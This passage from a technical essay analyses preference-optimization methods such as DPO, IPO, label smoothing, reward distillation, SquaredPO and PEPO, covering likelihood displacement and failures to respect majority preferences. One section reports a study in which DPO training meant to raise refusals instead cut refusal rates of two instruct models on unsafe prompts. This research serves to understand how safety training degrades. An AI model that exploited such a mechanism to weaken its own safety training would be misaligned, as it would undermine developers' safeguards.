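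If 20 percent of voters preferred "Never", training would stop once the implicit reward gap reached log 4. At β = 1, that happens when the second coordinate is about 2.8, where "No" has about 78 percent of the probability and "Yes" about 3 percent. At β = 0.1, the second coordinate has to reach about 28, and "Yes" then has nearly all the probability. Disagreement among voters therefore limits the displacement but does not prevent it when β is small.

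Pareto optimality holds for the pair in the data, since the policy makes "No" more likely than "Never". But if everyone also prefers "No" to "Yes", the policy violates that unanimous preference, which isn't in the data.

Razin and colleagues tested whether this could undo safety training. They took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and sampled two responses to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. DPO training on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, with similar drops on the test prompts.

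For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training resembled the case of "No" and "Never". Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. Many of the labels were therefore close to arbitrary, but DPO trained on each one as if the preference were certain.

Removing pairs of similar responses worked best. Razin and colleagues measured similarity by summing the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, taking the inner product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. High scores predicted large drops in the preferred response's probability, but edit distance between the two texts did not. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that rewards imitating the preferred response also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals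 less.

Later work has added other possible causes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests "semantic spillover", in which an update to one response also changes the probability of related ones. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues from an analysis of a single DPO update that probability tends to move to outputs that were already likely, so the starting model matters. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews earlier findings that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and so lost probability is likely to go to wrong ones.

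### Finite targets

IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one. For each pair it moves the change in log-odds towards a fixed target:

( log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)) − 1/(2β) )²

Here w is the winner and l is the loser. Training stops increasing the change once it reaches 1/(2β). For one pair with a certain winner and a uniform reference model, the policy produces the winner with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 62 percent at β = 1 and 99.3 percent at β = 0.1. A large β now keeps the policy close to the reference model, as intended.

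However, IPO ranks responses in the same order as DPO when both responses in each pair come independently from one distribution, because IPO uses the weighted win rate as the reward. For the five voters with equal sampling, IPO at β = 1 gives B 38 percent, A 35 percent and C 27 percent. B is still ahead of A, and C is more common than under DPO, although everyone prefers B to C.

One of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' experiments seems to contradict this. With four responses and β = 0.1, they report that IPO favored the fourth response, which beats each of the others 75 percent of the time, while DPO favored the first, which beats the second 99 percent of the time but loses to the other two. Under equal sampling, the fourth response has a win rate of 0.69 and the first 0.50, so DPO's exact optimum also ranks the fourth highest. Under independent sampling, the first response can rank highest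 only if the second makes up more than 51 percent of the samples, and IPO would then rank the first highest too. Their result must come from something else in the setup, such as unequal pair counts or incomplete optimization.

Because IPO's target is finite, the reference model can also affect how the policy ranks a pair again, even when preferences are unanimous. Chen, Malladi and colleagues prove that if the reference model favors the loser by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks the pair wrongly. At β = 0.1, this happens when the reference model makes the loser more than 148 times as likely as the winner. A difference in length between the two responses can be enough to produce a larger ratio.

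IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement either. Razin and colleagues found similar drops in the preferred word's probability with IPO in the single-prompt experiments. The reason, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, is that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability is from the reference model's.

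Label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers, keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but never treats a label as certain. The loser of each comparison gets a small weight ε as if it had won, and the winner gets 1 − ε. The effect is to replace each share P_ij with

(1 − 2ε)·P_ij + ε

Every share now lies between ε and 1 − ε, so the scores are finite for any set of responses that the comparisons connect. For a single pair with a deterministic preference, the score gap stops at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01.

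Under independent sampling, the weighted win rate W_i becomes (1 − 2ε)·W_i + ε. This increases with W_i when ε is below one half, so the ranking does not change. PO still holds and PMC still fails. For the five voters with ε = 0.1, B's score falls from 0.31 to 0.23 and C's rises from −1.24 to −0.93, but B remains above A.

Smoothing works well with majority relabeling. If developers relabel the five voters' pairs by majority and smooth with ε = 0.1, the scores stay finite, at about 1.63 for A, 0 for B and −1.63 for C. At β = 1 the policy follows the majority order, producing A 81 percent of the time, B 16 percent and C 3 percent. These percentages depend on ε and the number of responses, not on the size of the majorities, so a 51 percent majority for each pair would give the same policy. At β = 0.1, A again gets nearly all the probability.

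### Early stopping, distillation and pessimism

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, but Fisch and colleagues point out that the right time to stop differs between pairs. In their analysis of a simple model that ignores word order, the preferred response loses probability fastest when it shares most of its words with the rejected one. Stopping early enough for those pairs leaves pairs with less similar responses undertrained. Developers usually choose the stopping time by the loss on held-out data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues consider this unreliable because that loss is only loosely related to the quality of the model's responses (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026). Early stopping does not remove the majority failure either, since B is ahead of A from the first step in the five-voter example.

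Reward distillation brings back the separate reward model. Fisch and colleagues first fit an explicit reward r to the comparisons and then train the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in r, with the loss

( r(y1) − r(y2) − h(y1) + h(y2) )²

If r is finite everywhere and the training pairs cover all responses, distillation produces the optimum of the penalized objective for r. The pairs need no labels, so developers can use as many as they like. But the finite target comes from the reward model, which would diverge if trained on deterministic labels without regularization. If r is the exact Bradley–Terry fit to the five voters' preferences, distillation produces the same policy as DPO, with B above A.

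They also propose a pessimistic version of DPO, which adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

L_DPO(π) + γ Σ_y π_ref(y) log( π_ref(y)/π(y) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two policies in the opposite order from the RLHF objective. It grows without limit as the probability of any response that the reference model can produce approaches zero, so it also limits how far the preferred response's probability can fall. For a single pair in which one response always wins, with β = 1, γ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the policy converges to a probability of about 95 percent for the winner.

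The effect on the ranking is easy to work out when both responses come from the reference model, as in Rafailov and colleagues' procedure. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response i,

W_i = S(r_i) + (γ/β)·( π(i)/π_ref(i) − 1 )

where r_i is the implicit reward and S is the increasing function from the earlier proofs. The ratio π(i)/π_ref(i) also increases with r_i, in the same way for every response. The ranking therefore still follows the weighted win rate, and the majority failure remains.

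Fisch and colleagues tested their methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using training sets in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Distillation, especially its pessimistic form, did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased, and about as well when they were not. This is evidence that distillation is robust to a misleading correlation, but it doesn't show that distillation is robust to disagreement between voters.

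Two papers from 2026 address over-optimization, in which a model's responses get worse as its training loss improves. Pipano and colleagues replace t·log t in the penalty with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, so the restricted penalty no longer favors lowering every compared response. Their method, SquaredPO, uses the implicit reward β·(log t)/t. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries at β = 0.01 and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model. The win rates were:

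| passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After four passes, DPO had made the model clearly worse. SquaredPO avoided this but, with a win rate of 51 percent, hardly improved the model. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.63 percent kept falling in every later pass with DPO, compared with 4.21 percent with SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

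SquaredPO still has no finite optimum for a pair with a deterministic preference, because its implicit reward (log t)/t, where t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, goes to minus infinity as the loser's probability goes to zero. But the loser's probability has to fall much less to reach the same loss. At β = 0.01, with the winner's probability unchanged, a loss of 0.01 requires the loser's probability to fall to about 1 percent of its reference value, whereas DPO requires it to fall by a factor of e^(−460). The drawback for the axioms is that SquaredPO's implicit reward decreases once a response is more than e times as likely as under the reference model, so a higher implicit reward no longer always means a larger increase in probability.

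Barla and colleagues limit the gap in implicit reward directly. Their method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data, corrects them to a common scale, and combines them by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each response. A response that only one policy favors, perhaps because of an unlucky label, therefore gets little probability. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and good results on one with 34 billion.

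If the scores are otherwise unrestricted and sampling is independent, capping their range can create ties at the top and bottom of the win-rate ranking but never reverses the order of two responses. Combining the policies by their lowest probability could change the order. We cannot tell how from PEPO's guarantee, because it assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that assumption the majority failure cannot occur with unlimited data, so the guarantee does not cover voters like the five in the example.
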